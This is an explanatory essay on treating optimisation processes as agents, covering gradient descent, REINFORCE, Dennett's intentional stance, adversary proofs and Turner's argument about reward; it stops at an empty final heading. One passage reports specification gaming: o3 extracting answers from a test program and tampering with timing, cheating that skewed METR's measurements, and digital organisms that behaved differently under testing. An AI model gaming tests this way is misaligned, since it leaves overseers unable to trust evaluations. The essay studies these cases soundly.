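# Reasoning about optimisation processes as if they were agents

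## What it means to treat an optimiser as an agent

Many algorithms work by searching for whatever scores best on some measure. People who work with them often predict the outcome by asking what a person who wanted a high score would do in the algorithm's position. An engineer who says that a game-playing program "wants" points, or that a language model "tries" to please the people who rate its answers, is reasoning this way. People were already complaining about this habit in 1985, when the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called anthropomorphism in his field "so pervasive that many of my colleagues don't realize how pernicious it is".

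In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) measured how common anthropomorphic wording has become. They took 158,847 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024 whose abstracts mentioned a "system", "network" or "model", and used a small language model to compute whether "he" or "she" would fit in place of that word better than "it". In January 2023, 34% of the abstracts had at least one sentence where "he" or "she" fit better. By December 2024 the share was 40%, and 48% among papers on large language models. Because one such sentence is enough to count an abstract, the figures are weak evidence of how many researchers reason from the metaphor. Ibrahim and Cheng would keep the metaphor, which they find useful, but they think the field depends on it too much.

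Judging the metaphor takes some acquaintance with the machinery underneath, which is simpler than the talk about it suggests.

### Optimisation without an agent

An *optimisation process*, or optimiser, is a procedure that searches for or selects things that score well on some measure, called its *objective*. The objective can be a loss, which the process lowers, or a reward or fitness, which it raises. Natural selection is an optimisation process whose objective is reproductive success. Most modern machine learning uses *gradient descent*, and a model with a single adjustable number is enough to show how it works.

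Suppose a program predicts taxi fares by multiplying the miles driven by a number $w$, and the true rate is 3 pounds a mile. On a one-mile ride the program is wrong by $w - 3$, and squaring the error gives a loss of $L(w) = (w-3)^2$. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss at the current $w$, which is $2(w-3)$, and moves $w$ some way downhill:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \cdot 2(w-3)$$

The engineer picks the step size $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a start at $w = 0$, the slope is −6, so $w$ moves to 0.6, then to 1.08, then to 1.46. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and after twenty steps $w$ is within 0.04 of the true rate. Training a large neural network uses the same procedure, but adjusts billions of numbers instead of one.

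We can describe this without mentioning an agent. Under one definition, a system is an *optimising system* if it tends to move from a broad range of starting states towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. The taxi program meets this definition because $w$ heads back to 3 even if we stop the program halfway, overwrite $w$ with 50 and restart it. A ball in a valley also meets it, since the ball still ends up at the bottom after a nudge. Billiard balls don't, because shifting one while they are moving makes them all come to rest somewhere else. A growing tree meets the definition even if somebody cuts off a branch, though nobody could separate the part of the tree that does the optimising from the part being optimised.

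The definition, which is close to what mathematicians call an attractor, doesn't quite match the usual meaning of optimisation. It seems to include a metal bar whose temperature evens out, which most people wouldn't call optimisation. It also seems to leave out a program that finds the best fare by setting $2(w-3)$ to zero and solving, because the program follows no path that could be disturbed, though it surely optimises. Still, the definition lets one say that a process reliably ends up at good scores without saying that anything in it wants them.

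### The reinforcement-learning loop

Talk of agents is thickest in *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns from scores on its own behaviour instead of from worked answers. The part that behaves is the *policy*, a rule that maps situations to actions. It can be as plain as a lookup table or as elaborate as a neural network with a search on top. Training runs in a loop:

1. **Act.** The policy receives a situation and produces an action.
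2. **Score.** A separate piece of code computes a number, the *reward*, from what happened.
3. **Update.** A formula, the *update rule*, changes the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.
4. **Repeat.** The changed policy acts, and its actions supply the next round of scores.

A toy case illustrates the third step. Button A gives a reward of 1 and button B gives nothing. The policy is a single number $\theta$, and it presses A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so $\theta = 0$ gives even odds. A standard update rule, with a step size of 1, adds the reward times $(1-p)$ to $\theta$ after a press of A and subtracts the reward times $p$ after a press of B. If the first press is A, $\theta$ rises from 0 to 0.5 and the probability of A rises to 62%. If the next press is B, the reward is 0, so $\theta$ doesn't change. Another press of A raises the probability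 to 71%, and after a few hundred presses the policy will typically press A more than 99% of the time. The reward is used only in the third step, as a multiplier in the update, and the policy has no input through which it could receive the reward.

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the learner in this loop the "agent" and the rest the "environment". In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but not of an agent. The environment model is the Markov decision process, in which the current state is all one needs to predict the next state and reward. Abel and colleagues also quote the field's main textbook, in which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write that the agent is "always trying" to get more reward. In the two-button example, it is hard to say what that description refers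 to. It more or less fits the policy and the update rule taken together, but it does not fit $\theta$.

Alex Turner objects to the vocabulary for this reason in *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*. Researchers were calling policies "agents" by 1995, before deep learning, so the name can't be based on evidence about the inner workings of today's networks. He prefers "policy" until someone has found planning or goals in the particular network. A commenter on the essay would keep "agent" and correct mistaken intuitions as they come up, because changing a field's terms is hard. Either approach works as long as nobody treats the name as evidence that a network plans or has goals.

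### Three ways of predicting one machine

An agent description can predict well even when the name is an accident, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of when it does. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, one applies the laws of physics to the machine's electrical state. From the *design stance*, one uses knowledge of how the program works and assumes that each part does its job. From the *intentional stance*, one finds the most rational move given the aims of chess and the information the machine has, and expects the machine to make it. Dennett assigns the physical stance to the repairman, the design stance to the person rewriting the program, and the intentional stance to the machine's opponent.

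In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) sets out the intentional stance as a series of steps. The predictor first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then attributes to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have. The beliefs are roughly all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. The desires depend on its place and purpose. The predictor then expects it to do whatever would best serve those desires if those beliefs were true. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downward as the system shows flaws.

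The choice of stance depends mostly on how much effort each one takes. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an introduction to Dennett's idea, gives a rock sliding down a slope as a case for physics. We can predict its path precisely from gravity and friction. If we instead treat the rock as wanting to reach the bottom, we can predict where it will end up, but not its path or when it will arrive.

A thermostat is best explained from the design stance. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives the intentional explanation that the thermostat closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it at 65, and thought that closing the switch would get it there. This predicts the thermostat's behaviour correctly, but so does "the switch closes below 65". Bennett sees more use for intentional explanations when an animal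 gets food in many ways, each triggered by different sensations. A physiologist might find nothing that those behaviours share and other behaviours lack, but "it is looking for food" groups them together. A thermostat has only one way of producing one result, so an intentional explanation has no varied behaviours to group.

A chess program is easier to predict by treating it as an agent than by studying its circuits or its design. Tracing the circuits is hopeless, and Dennett reported in 1971 that the best programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design. A modern Go program is no easier to predict in these ways, because its skill lies in millions of numbers set by gradient descent. But a player who asks which moves are good can cut a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen. Often none of these stands out as the most likely, but the shortlist is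 still far more than the other two methods provide for the same effort.

The intentional stance is riskier than the design stance. Predictions from both fail when a part breaks, but intentional predictions also fail where the design is not optimal. For example, an opponent who assumes that the program has seen a trap five moves ahead will be wrong if it searches only four. Dennett therefore recommended the intentional stance when there is reason to think a design is near-optimal and the other stances are impractical. His example of such a reason was natural selection. Training on an objective is a similar reason, which is why the stance suits optimisers better than rocks.

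However, successful prediction alone does little to show that a system is an agent. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. These beliefs and desires correctly predict that the lectern will stay put, but anyone could predict that without them. Formal tests of agency depend on comparing the agent description with a simpler one.

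Dennett later claimed, in 1981, that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the fullest sense. One can use the recipe without accepting this. In his earlier paper, he observed only that the calculation comes out the same whether one speaks of a computer's beliefs or of its stored information. An *as-if agent*, in that modest sense, is a system that people describe as having goals and beliefs because the description predicts its behaviour, however it works internally.

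### Who wants the reward?

The recipe begins with "the thing whose behaviour one wants to predict", and people in machine learning are often vague about which thing that is. For example, "the AI" in the sentence "the AI wants reward" can refer to at least four things.

The claim may be about the **training process**, in which case it means that the update rule changes the policy in directions that tend to raise reward. This is true for the two buttons, as anybody can check by reading the formula. It describes only what happens during training.

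Often the speaker means the **trained model**, which is the policy running with the update rule switched off. The sentence then means that the policy considers what would earn reward and chooses its actions accordingly. That is false of the two-button policy, which contains only one number, and that number doesn't represent reward. So in the same experiment, the six-year-old's sentence is true of the training process but false of the policy it produces. People disagree about whether it is true of large language models, and the formula cannot settle the question.

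Biologists face the same division, with evolution corresponding to the training process and the organism to the trained model. *Concepts of Agency in Biology (Okasha 2023)* summarises the philosopher Samir Okasha's account of their approach. They treat an organism, or sometimes a gene or a group, as if it were an agent in order to understand how evolution shaped it, and they leave open whether it really has an agent's attributes. They do not typically treat evolution itself this way.

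People also personify the **environment or the worst-case input**, meaning whatever a system has to withstand. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking the second-best, and that he could protect his water pump by giving the lightning a more obvious route. Computer scientists do something similar when they imagine an adversary who picks the most damaging input for a program. "The AI wants reward" can likewise serve as a warning to whoever wrote the scoring code. If that person would be unhappy with what something searching for the easiest route to a high score would find, then a bad behaviour with a high score exists, though an actual training run might not arrive at it.

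Finally, the verb is literally true of the **designers**. *Reward is the optimization target* argues that the agents who maximise a reward function are the capabilities researchers, who design, build and test the strongest systems they can. On this reading, the sentence is about a laboratory and helps to predict which methods the staff will keep or drop. One reply to the essay agreed that the point was worth making but doubted that this human selection is strong enough to produce policies that themselves care about reward. The claim that it does produce such policies is about the trained model and needs its own evidence.

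### Taking the metaphor literally

Dennett defended his method as "conceptually innocent" anthropomorphism. Someone predicting the behaviour of creatures on a distant planet would assume that they are rational, perceive and act, but not that they share human hopes and foibles. People who take the agent metaphor literally assume more. They see that a process raises a score and credit it with other attributes that a person seeking a high score would have.

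When we treat an optimiser as an agent, it is easy to assume by mistake that it has foresight. If the step size in the taxi example is 1.1 instead of 0.1, $w$ jumps from 0 to 6.6, then to −1.32, then to 8.18, and the loss grows without limit. A person who wanted a low loss would foresee this after two steps at most. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, which doesn't show whether the next step will overshoot.

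This procedure also has no memory of earlier steps. It stores only the current value of $w$, so a run reset to 50 continues exactly like a run that started at 50. Some variants do keep a running average of past slopes. The objective is the same in both cases, so one has to look at the algorithm to know whether it uses past steps.

Picturing a rational agent is more likely to mislead when the rewards are tied. Suppose both buttons give a reward of 1. Under the update rule given above, whichever button the policy happens to press first becomes the more likely one, at 62% to 38%. The pushes towards A and B cancel on average, but $\theta$ wanders, and the policy will spend long stretches pressing almost only one button, with chance determining which. A forecaster who pictures a rational agent might instead expect the presses to stay about even, since such an agent has no reason to favour either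 button. A forecast of the form "it gains nothing by doing that, so it won't" fails here because the update rule can favour one button even when the objective doesn't.

Finally, people assume a desire for the score itself. If we train the two-button policy on the original payoffs until it nearly always presses A, and then delete the code that computes the reward, it will keep pressing A, whereas a person who was pressing A for the money would stop. A more complicated policy might contain something that deserves to be called a desire for the score, but a rising score during training does not establish that it does.

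## Using an imagined opponent or score-seeker to predict outcomes

Computer scientists routinely use personification in proofs about algorithms, and it doesn't weaken the proofs. They usually imagine an adversary who picks a program's input. A puzzle about eight numbers shows how this works.

### An opponent who hides the largest number

A program must find the largest of eight different numbers in a row. It can't read the numbers directly and can only compare them two at a time. Seven comparisons are enough, because the program can go along the row and keep track of which number is the largest so far. Could a better program always do it with six?

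Counting the possible answers rules out only programs that ask fewer than three questions, because three questions with two answers each can distinguish eight outcomes. Three are in fact enough for a program that may ask anything, such as whether the largest number is in an odd-numbered position, as Erickson (2010) notes in *Lower Bounds*. A proof that more are needed therefore has to use the restriction to comparisons. In a knockout tournament among eight numbers, the winner takes part in only three comparisons, although the whole tournament still needs seven. A proof therefore can't assume that the largest number must be compared directly with each of the other seven just because some programs work that way. OpenDSA's *Senior Algorithms*, an online textbook, calls this kind of argument a fallacy.

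The adversary in Erickson's proof only pretends to have chosen the numbers. He answers at first as if the first number were 1, the second 2 and so on up to 8. Whenever a number is the smaller of a pair, he crosses it off, because the program can now rule it out as the largest. Each comparison crosses off at most one new number, so after six comparisons at least two are left, including the eighth, which is never the smaller of a pair.

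Suppose the program plays the knockout tournament without the final. It compares the first number with the second, the third with the fourth, the fifth with the sixth and the seventh with the eighth. Then it compares the second with the fourth and the sixth with the eighth, which leaves only the fourth and eighth numbers. If the program names the eighth, the adversary announces that the fourth number was 9 all along. This is consistent with his earlier answers, since the fourth number won both of its comparisons as a 4 and would have won them as a 9. If the program names any other number, he leaves the row as it was. The program is wrong in both cases, and it had no way to tell him from an honest person who had picked the numbers in advance. He can do this to every program that stops after six comparisons, because he doesn't need to know which comparisons are coming.

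We can take the adversary out of this proof. Let $A$ be any program that makes at most six comparisons, and run it on the list $x = (1, 2, \dots, 8)$. Some position $k$ other than 8 holds a number that never came out smaller. Let $x'$ be the same list with a 9 in position $k$. Every comparison that $A$ made on $x$ has the same result on $x'$, so $A$ makes the same comparisons on both lists and gives the same answer. But the largest number is in position 8 of $x$ and position $k$ of $x'$, so $A$ is wrong on one of them. For lists of eight numbers, then,

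$$\forall A\ \exists x:\quad A \text{ makes at least 7 comparisons on } x\ \text{ or answers wrongly on } x.$$

The existence of two lists that $A$ can't distinguish now replaces the adversary's power to change his mind, and his wish to prolong the game no longer appears.

### An opponent who chooses the losses

Adversaries also appear in *online learning*, where a program makes a long series of predictions and learns the result of each before making the next. Suppose it can consult ten weather forecasters, whom researchers call experts. Each day it follows one of them, and afterwards every expert receives a loss, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a completely wrong one.

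A statistician might assume that the weather follows some probability distribution. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, in *How to Use Expert Advice*, make no assumption about where the sequence comes from, which amounts to letting an adversary choose it. Nobody can then promise a low loss, since the adversary could make all ten experts hopeless every day. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, therefore use the experts themselves as the baseline. The *regret* after $T$ rounds is the program's total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert, picked with hindsight:

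$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{t,i}\,\ell_{t,i} \;-\; \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_{t,i}$$

Here $\ell_{t,i}$ is the loss of expert $i$ in round $t$, and $p_{t,i}$ is the probability that the program follows that expert, so the first term is the program's expected loss.

Thinking about the adversary explains why the formula contains probabilities. The program does far better if it picks its expert at random than if it follows a fixed rule. An adversary who knew the rule could, in each round, give a loss of 1 to the expert the program was about to follow and 0 to the other nine. Over 10,000 rounds the program would lose 10,000. The experts' losses would also total 10,000, so the best of the ten would have lost at most 1,000, and the regret would be at least 9,000.

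The standard method is *multiplicative weights*, and *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a version called Hedge. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, and the program picks an expert with probability proportional to its weight. After each round it shrinks the weights according to the losses:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\, e^{-\eta\, \ell_{t,i}}$$

If we set $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, the regret is at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$, whatever losses the adversary chooses. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, $\eta$ is about 0.043, so the worst possible forecast reduces an expert's weight by about 4%. The regret is at most about 107, so if the best expert loses 2,000 in total, the program's expected loss is at most about 2,107.

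The proof keeps track of the total weight $W$, which starts at $N$. Write $L$ for the program's expected total loss and $L^*$ for the best expert's total loss. The best expert's weight ends at $e^{-\eta L^*}$, so $W$ can't end lower than that. On the other hand, $W$ must shrink whenever the program does badly, because the program does badly only when experts with a lot of weight do. An inequality due to Hoeffding makes this exact. In each round, $\ln W$ changes by at most $-\eta$ times the expected loss, plus $\eta^2/8$. Putting the two facts together gives

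$$-\eta L^* \;\le\; \ln W_{\text{final}} \;\le\; \ln N - \eta L + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L - L^* \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The chosen $\eta$ makes the last two terms equal, at about 54 each in the example. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove the bound this way and report that no better bound holds in general. Some textbooks give a bound of $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$, which is twice as large. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives that version from a looser estimate and leaves the tighter one as an exercise.

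This proof doesn't involve an adversary either. The losses can be any numbers between 0 and 1, so the bound holds for real weather too. But a bound that holds for all such losses is a poor forecast of what will happen on ordinary data, because the weather isn't chosen to make predictions fail. Neuteboom (2020), in *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment*, points out that several experts are often good at once and describes an algorithm whose bound is much smaller in that case.

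"Regret" is a personification too, and it can mislead. Suppose there are only two experts, one right in each of the first 5,000 rounds and wrong in the next 5,000, the other the reverse. Each loses 5,000. A program that also loses 5,000 has a regret of zero, though a person who had followed the first expert throughout would surely regret not switching halfway. Neuteboom deals with such changes by measuring regret over shorter periods.

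### A person who cares only for the score

Before training a system, an engineer can imagine a score-seeker, a less hostile figure than an opponent. The score-seeker has read the scoring rule, doesn't care what it is for, and will do anything to raise the score. Asking what the score-seeker would do is a good way to find possible cases of *specification gaming*, in which a system scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend.

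The best-known case comes from *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program they had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for progress towards the finish. The program circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average. Someone who knew that the targets reappear and cared only about points might well have thought of this strategy before any training.

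*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects many such stories, which had built up over years among researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures by artificial selection. In one, creatures selected for moving fast grew tall and rigid and then fell over, which counted as speed. In another, an automatic repair system had to fix a faulty sorting program. The "repaired" program returned an empty list, which passed the test because nothing in an empty list is out of order. In a third, Charles Ofria wanted to remove mutations that made his digital organisms copy themselves faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment. Organisms soon evolved that stopped copying themselves during the test and resumed outside it. People retell these stories because they are surprising, so they don't show how often such things happen.

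Language models now do the same on tests of programming and research. In June 2025, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported on a task in which OpenAI's o3 model was supposed to speed up a piece of code. Instead, the model wrote code that searched the running test program for the correct answer, returned it, and interfered with the timing.

A year later, cheating was distorting METR's main measurement, a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours under a third scoring method. METR did not consider the figures robust.

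The imagined score-seeker is a good guide to all these cases because selection depends only on the score, even though a falling creature and a language model have almost nothing in common inside. Suppose one candidate in a thousand uses a loophole and leaves 1.2 offspring for every one left by a candidate that doesn't. Each generation multiplies the odds of the loophole by 1.2, much as Hedge multiplies its weights. The odds start at 1 to 999, pass 1 to 1 after 38 generations, and reach about 1,000 to 1 after another 38. The calculation is the same however the loophole works. Gradient descent doesn't breed candidates, but the update rule in the two-button example has a similar effect, since it makes whatever preceded a high reward more likely.

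The same arithmetic shows a limit of imagining a score-seeker. If no candidate ever happens upon the loophole, the share of candidates using it starts at zero and stays there, even though a person might have spotted it just by reading the rules. The falling creature also didn't need to want a high score to get one.

### McCarthy's defence and Dijkstra's objection

John McCarthy argues in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is legitimate to say a machine believes or wants something when the statement gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considers such a statement useful when it helps somebody understand, predict or repair the machine.

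He thought this could hold even for a program whose full text we have. We usually can't observe a running program's state. Simulating it may be a billion times too slow, or may require facts about its surroundings that nobody has. And a statement about its beliefs and goals may give us general information about its behaviour that no finite number of simulations would.

McCarthy's best examples are about repairs. If a shared computer won't run a user's program, the system may believe that the user doesn't want to run it, that it has just run, or that the user has used up his quota. An engineer can often test each of these possibilities with little knowledge of the system's internals. When McCarthy's own house was too hot upstairs, he similarly asked which thermostat mistakenly believed that something was too cold. Neither did. One of the controllers had "tried" to shut off the hot water but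 "couldn't" because a valve was stuck. Describing the system in mental terms suggested possible faults, but a plumber still had to inspect it to find the actual one.

He used this vocabulary sparingly, though. He ascribed only three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and none to a stone. He also conceded that an account of someone's beliefs and goals always leaves some behaviour unpredicted, whereas the higher-level description of a computer fully determines what a program will do, so a programmer can forget about transistors.

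Edsger Dijkstra wanted people to stop describing programs as if they were agents. In *The fruits of misunderstanding* (1983), he ranked anthropomorphism as the worst of the misleading analogies in computing. In *On anthropomorphism in science* (1985), he argued that a programmer who says one component "wants to talk to" another puts himself in the component's place and, because people live in time, follows the program's execution one event after another. Dijkstra thought the number of possible executions grows too fast for this approach, so the programmer misses some and his design ends up full of bugs. He wanted programmers to treat the program text as a formula and prove things about it without picturing it running.

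Dijkstra illustrated this with a puzzle in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988). An 8-by-8 grid is missing two opposite corner squares, and the puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining 62. Somebody who imagines laying the dominoes has an enormous number of arrangements to try. But if the grid is coloured like a chessboard, every domino covers one white square and one black. The missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other, and no arrangement can work. The same argument applies to any other rectangle with sides of even length. McCarthy had used the puzzle in 1979 as an example of a creative proof, because the colours don't appear in the question.

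Dijkstra also made an objection that has less to do with programming. He argued that people who adopt the metaphor lose control over which human traits come with it. He had once watched a film of an amoeba dividing, and a hundred scientists in the audience sighed with relief when the two halves separated. He suggested that university departments fine people for anthropomorphic talk, from a quarter for an undergraduate to five dollars for a faculty member.

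Dijkstra and McCarthy were mostly concerned with different jobs. Dijkstra had in mind a programmer who wants to prove that a program matches an exact statement of what it should do. Someone predicting what a training run will produce is closer to McCarthy with his heating, because nobody has an exact statement of what it means to race a boat sensibly, and the trained program is a mass of numbers that nobody wrote.

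Part of Dijkstra's advice still applies, though, because the scoring rule is often short enough to treat as a formula. If circling the lagoon earns $r$ points a second and racing to the finish earns $F$ points in total, then circling for $t$ seconds scores higher whenever $rt > F$. An engineer can work that out without imagining a score-seeker or a lap of the course.

### Translating the metaphor away

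A defender of the metaphor can reply that it does no harm as long as we can replace it with a literal statement. The proof about the eight numbers is good evidence for this, and it also answers Dijkstra's main objection. A program limited to six comparisons chooses each pair based on the answers so far, so it has up to 63 decision points, with 28 possible pairs at each. That allows about $10^{91}$ different plans. The adversary defeats them all with one strategy. In this case, imagining a person led to the kind of argument Dijkstra recommended, one that deals with a huge set without going through its members.

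Translating an adversary's strategy into an explicit procedure also exposes mistakes. Erickson (2009), in *Adversary Arguments*, considers programs that inspect a string of bits to find out whether it contains a 0 followed immediately by a 1. If the length is even, an adversary can force the program to inspect every bit. He commits himself only to 1s at the front and 0s at the back, and answers so that the number of undecided bits in between stays even. This idea is right, but the short procedure given for it in the notes swaps odd and even. On a string of two bits, a program that inspects the first bit gets the answer 1, which rules out the pattern, so it can stop there. Answering 0 would have forced it to inspect the second bit too. Such a slip is much harder to overlook in a few lines of code, which anyone can try on a short string, than in a description of a clever opponent, whom it is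 easy to trust to answer correctly.

In specification gaming, the metaphor translates less completely into literal terms. "A score-seeker would circle in the lagoon" implies that circling scores higher than racing, which arithmetic can confirm. But whether the trained program will circle also depends on what training finds, so the metaphor is probably more reliable for checking a scoring rule than for forecasting a particular run.

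Research on teaching can partly answer whether people notice when a metaphor stops working. Mark Guzdial, a computer science professor who studies how people learn the subject, argues in *Communications of the ACM* that Dijkstra's advice is probably impossible to follow. He says people learn by connecting new ideas to earlier experience, and students who memorise material without such connections may pass the test but can't really use what they know. He agrees with Dijkstra that all the metaphors have limits. *Metaphors we teach by* (2014), one of the studies he cites, examined how teachers deal with a metaphor when it breaks down.

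Guzdial and two colleagues, Amber Solomon and Betsy DiSalvo, have also been studying videos of students working on recursion, in which a function calls itself. Some students begin by describing the function as "going" until a final simple case "stops" it. This description leaves out the work that the program still has to do after the last call. The students then switch to describing the program as going "down" a stack of calls and behaving differently "on the way back up". There is no up or down in the computer, but the second description includes the remaining work.

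These observations suggest that metaphors are hard to do without and that students can switch to another when one stops working. They don't show that students would learn less from a course of the kind Dijkstra wanted. He said that hundreds of freshmen a year had been taking one successfully since the early 1980s, though he gave no comparison with other courses. Students of recursion can also check their picture of a program by running it, whereas someone predicting the result of training doesn't yet have a trained system to run.

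## Separating the training process from the model it trains

People who reason about optimisers as agents most often go wrong by assuming that a trained model has the objective of the process that trained it. For example, when a company trains a program to maximise clicks, its critics conclude that the program wants clicks. It might, but that conclusion needs further argument, because training uses the reward only in the update, as in the two-button example. A few lines of algebra show where the update comes from and why it works the same way for a large network.

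### Where the reward enters

Let $\pi_\theta(a)$ be the probability that a policy with adjustable numbers $\theta$ takes action $a$, and let $r(a)$ be the reward for that action. The average reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)$. To raise it, the training process needs its slope with respect to $\theta$. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the slope is

$$\nabla J = \sum_a r(a)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(a).$$

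This sum is no use as it stands, because it includes the rewards of actions that the policy hasn't tried. But the slope of $\log \pi$ is $\nabla \pi / \pi$, so we can replace $\nabla \pi$ with $\pi \nabla \log \pi$:

$$\nabla J = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a) \,\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own actions. A program can therefore estimate it by letting the policy act and recording the rewards. With a single action as the sample, the update is

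$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\; r(a)\; \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a).$$

This is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Most methods now used to train language models by reward descend from it. The term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)$ is the direction to move $\theta$ to make the action more likely, and the reward multiplies it. A large reward therefore gives a long step, a reward of zero gives no step, and a negative reward reverses the direction.

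For a task with many steps, the probability of a whole episode is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms don't contain $\theta$, so they drop out of the slope. The algorithm can therefore improve a policy without any information about how actions lead to rewards, which a person trying to earn more would want to know first.

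In a language model, the policy is $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, the probability of the next word $y_t$ given the prompt $x$ and the words so far. The model receives only what is to the right of the bar, which doesn't include the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of these methods, calls the number in the reward's place the "gradient coefficient", a much less suggestive name than "reward".

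### Two buttons that pay the same

The formula also explains why the policy drifted towards one of two buttons that each gave a reward of 1, where a rational agent would have been indifferent. The policy in that example had a single adjustable number, but policies usually have one score per action. Let the scores $z_A$ and $z_B$ start at 0, and let the probability of A be $e^{z_A}/(e^{z_A}+e^{z_B})$, which is initially 0.5. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gives the REINFORCE update for this case. The score of the chosen action rises by $\eta$ times the reward times one minus its probability, and the score of every other action falls by $\eta$ times the reward times that action's own probability.

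With $\eta = 1$, a first press of A moves $z_A$ to 0.5 and $z_B$ to −0.5, and the probability of A rises to 0.73. A first press of B would have done the reverse, so the expected update is zero. When the rewards are equal, the expected update is zero from any starting point, because the probabilities sum to 1 and the expected reward is therefore constant.

The policy can move even when its expected update is zero. A second press of A would raise A's probability from 0.73 to 0.82, while a press of B would lower it to 0.39. Once A's probability reaches 0.99, B comes up about once in a hundred presses, and even then A's probability only falls to 0.93. REINFORCE is *unbiased*, meaning its steps are correct on average, but *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that the slope estimated from any one batch of experience can differ from the true slope.

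The same drift happens in training methods for language models. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports simulations of GRPO, a descendant of REINFORCE that scores each answer relative to others in its batch. Several answers were equally correct and began with equal probability. Some appeared more often by chance, the updates amplified the difference, and the policy ended up giving a single answer. Once an answer was so rare that batches were unlikely to include it, it got almost no updates and couldn't recover. The share of correct answers stayed high throughout, so an engineer watching only the reward would not have noticed the drift.

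What happens to tied actions also depends on the *baseline*, which isn't part of the objective. Engineers usually subtract it from the reward before multiplying, to make the steps less noisy. This doesn't change the expected update. But with a baseline of 1, the multiplier in the two-button example is always zero and the policy stays at 50% forever. With a baseline of 2, pressing A lowers its probability to 27%. Low baselines make the policy tend to repeat whatever action came first, which *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls "committal" behaviour. In its experiments with three actions and a variant of REINFORCE, a low baseline could make the policy settle quickly on an inferior action.

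### Turner's argument about trained policies

Most reinforcement-learning researchers would accept the algebra, but they disagree about what sort of policy training produces. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, gives the best-known argument that the policy usually won't seek reward. He defines a *reward optimiser* strictly, as something that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. By this definition, a person is a reward optimiser about pizza if they would rather have the pleasure without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure.

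Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is presumably processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the update that follows strengthens ways of dealing with them. The update would strengthen pursuit of the button if thoughts about the button had been guiding the robot's actions, but early in training they probably weren't. If the robot later becomes clever enough to work out what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button would change its network so that it pressed the button more often. If it cares about rubbish, that is a reason not to press it.

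Turner disputes the common reply that training must produce something that seeks reward because it selects for high reward. He argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that mainly pursue it. Knowing that training selects for high reward is therefore not enough to predict whether a trained policy will pursue reward or something that accompanies it.

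His claim is narrower than the title. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE. He also expects generally intelligent systems to care about reward somewhat, though not primarily. He withdrew the general claim that reward strengthens whichever computations preceded it, which was part of the original mechanism. The robot story relies on something similar, so it is best read as a plausible account of early training. The algebra guarantees only that a small enough step makes the rewarded action more likely, through whatever change to the network does that most directly.

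Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the title suggests there is only one target. He prefers to talk about the target of the algorithm and the target of the policy separately and to avoid "the agent's target", wording that would prevent many arguments.

### Breeding dogs and editing brains

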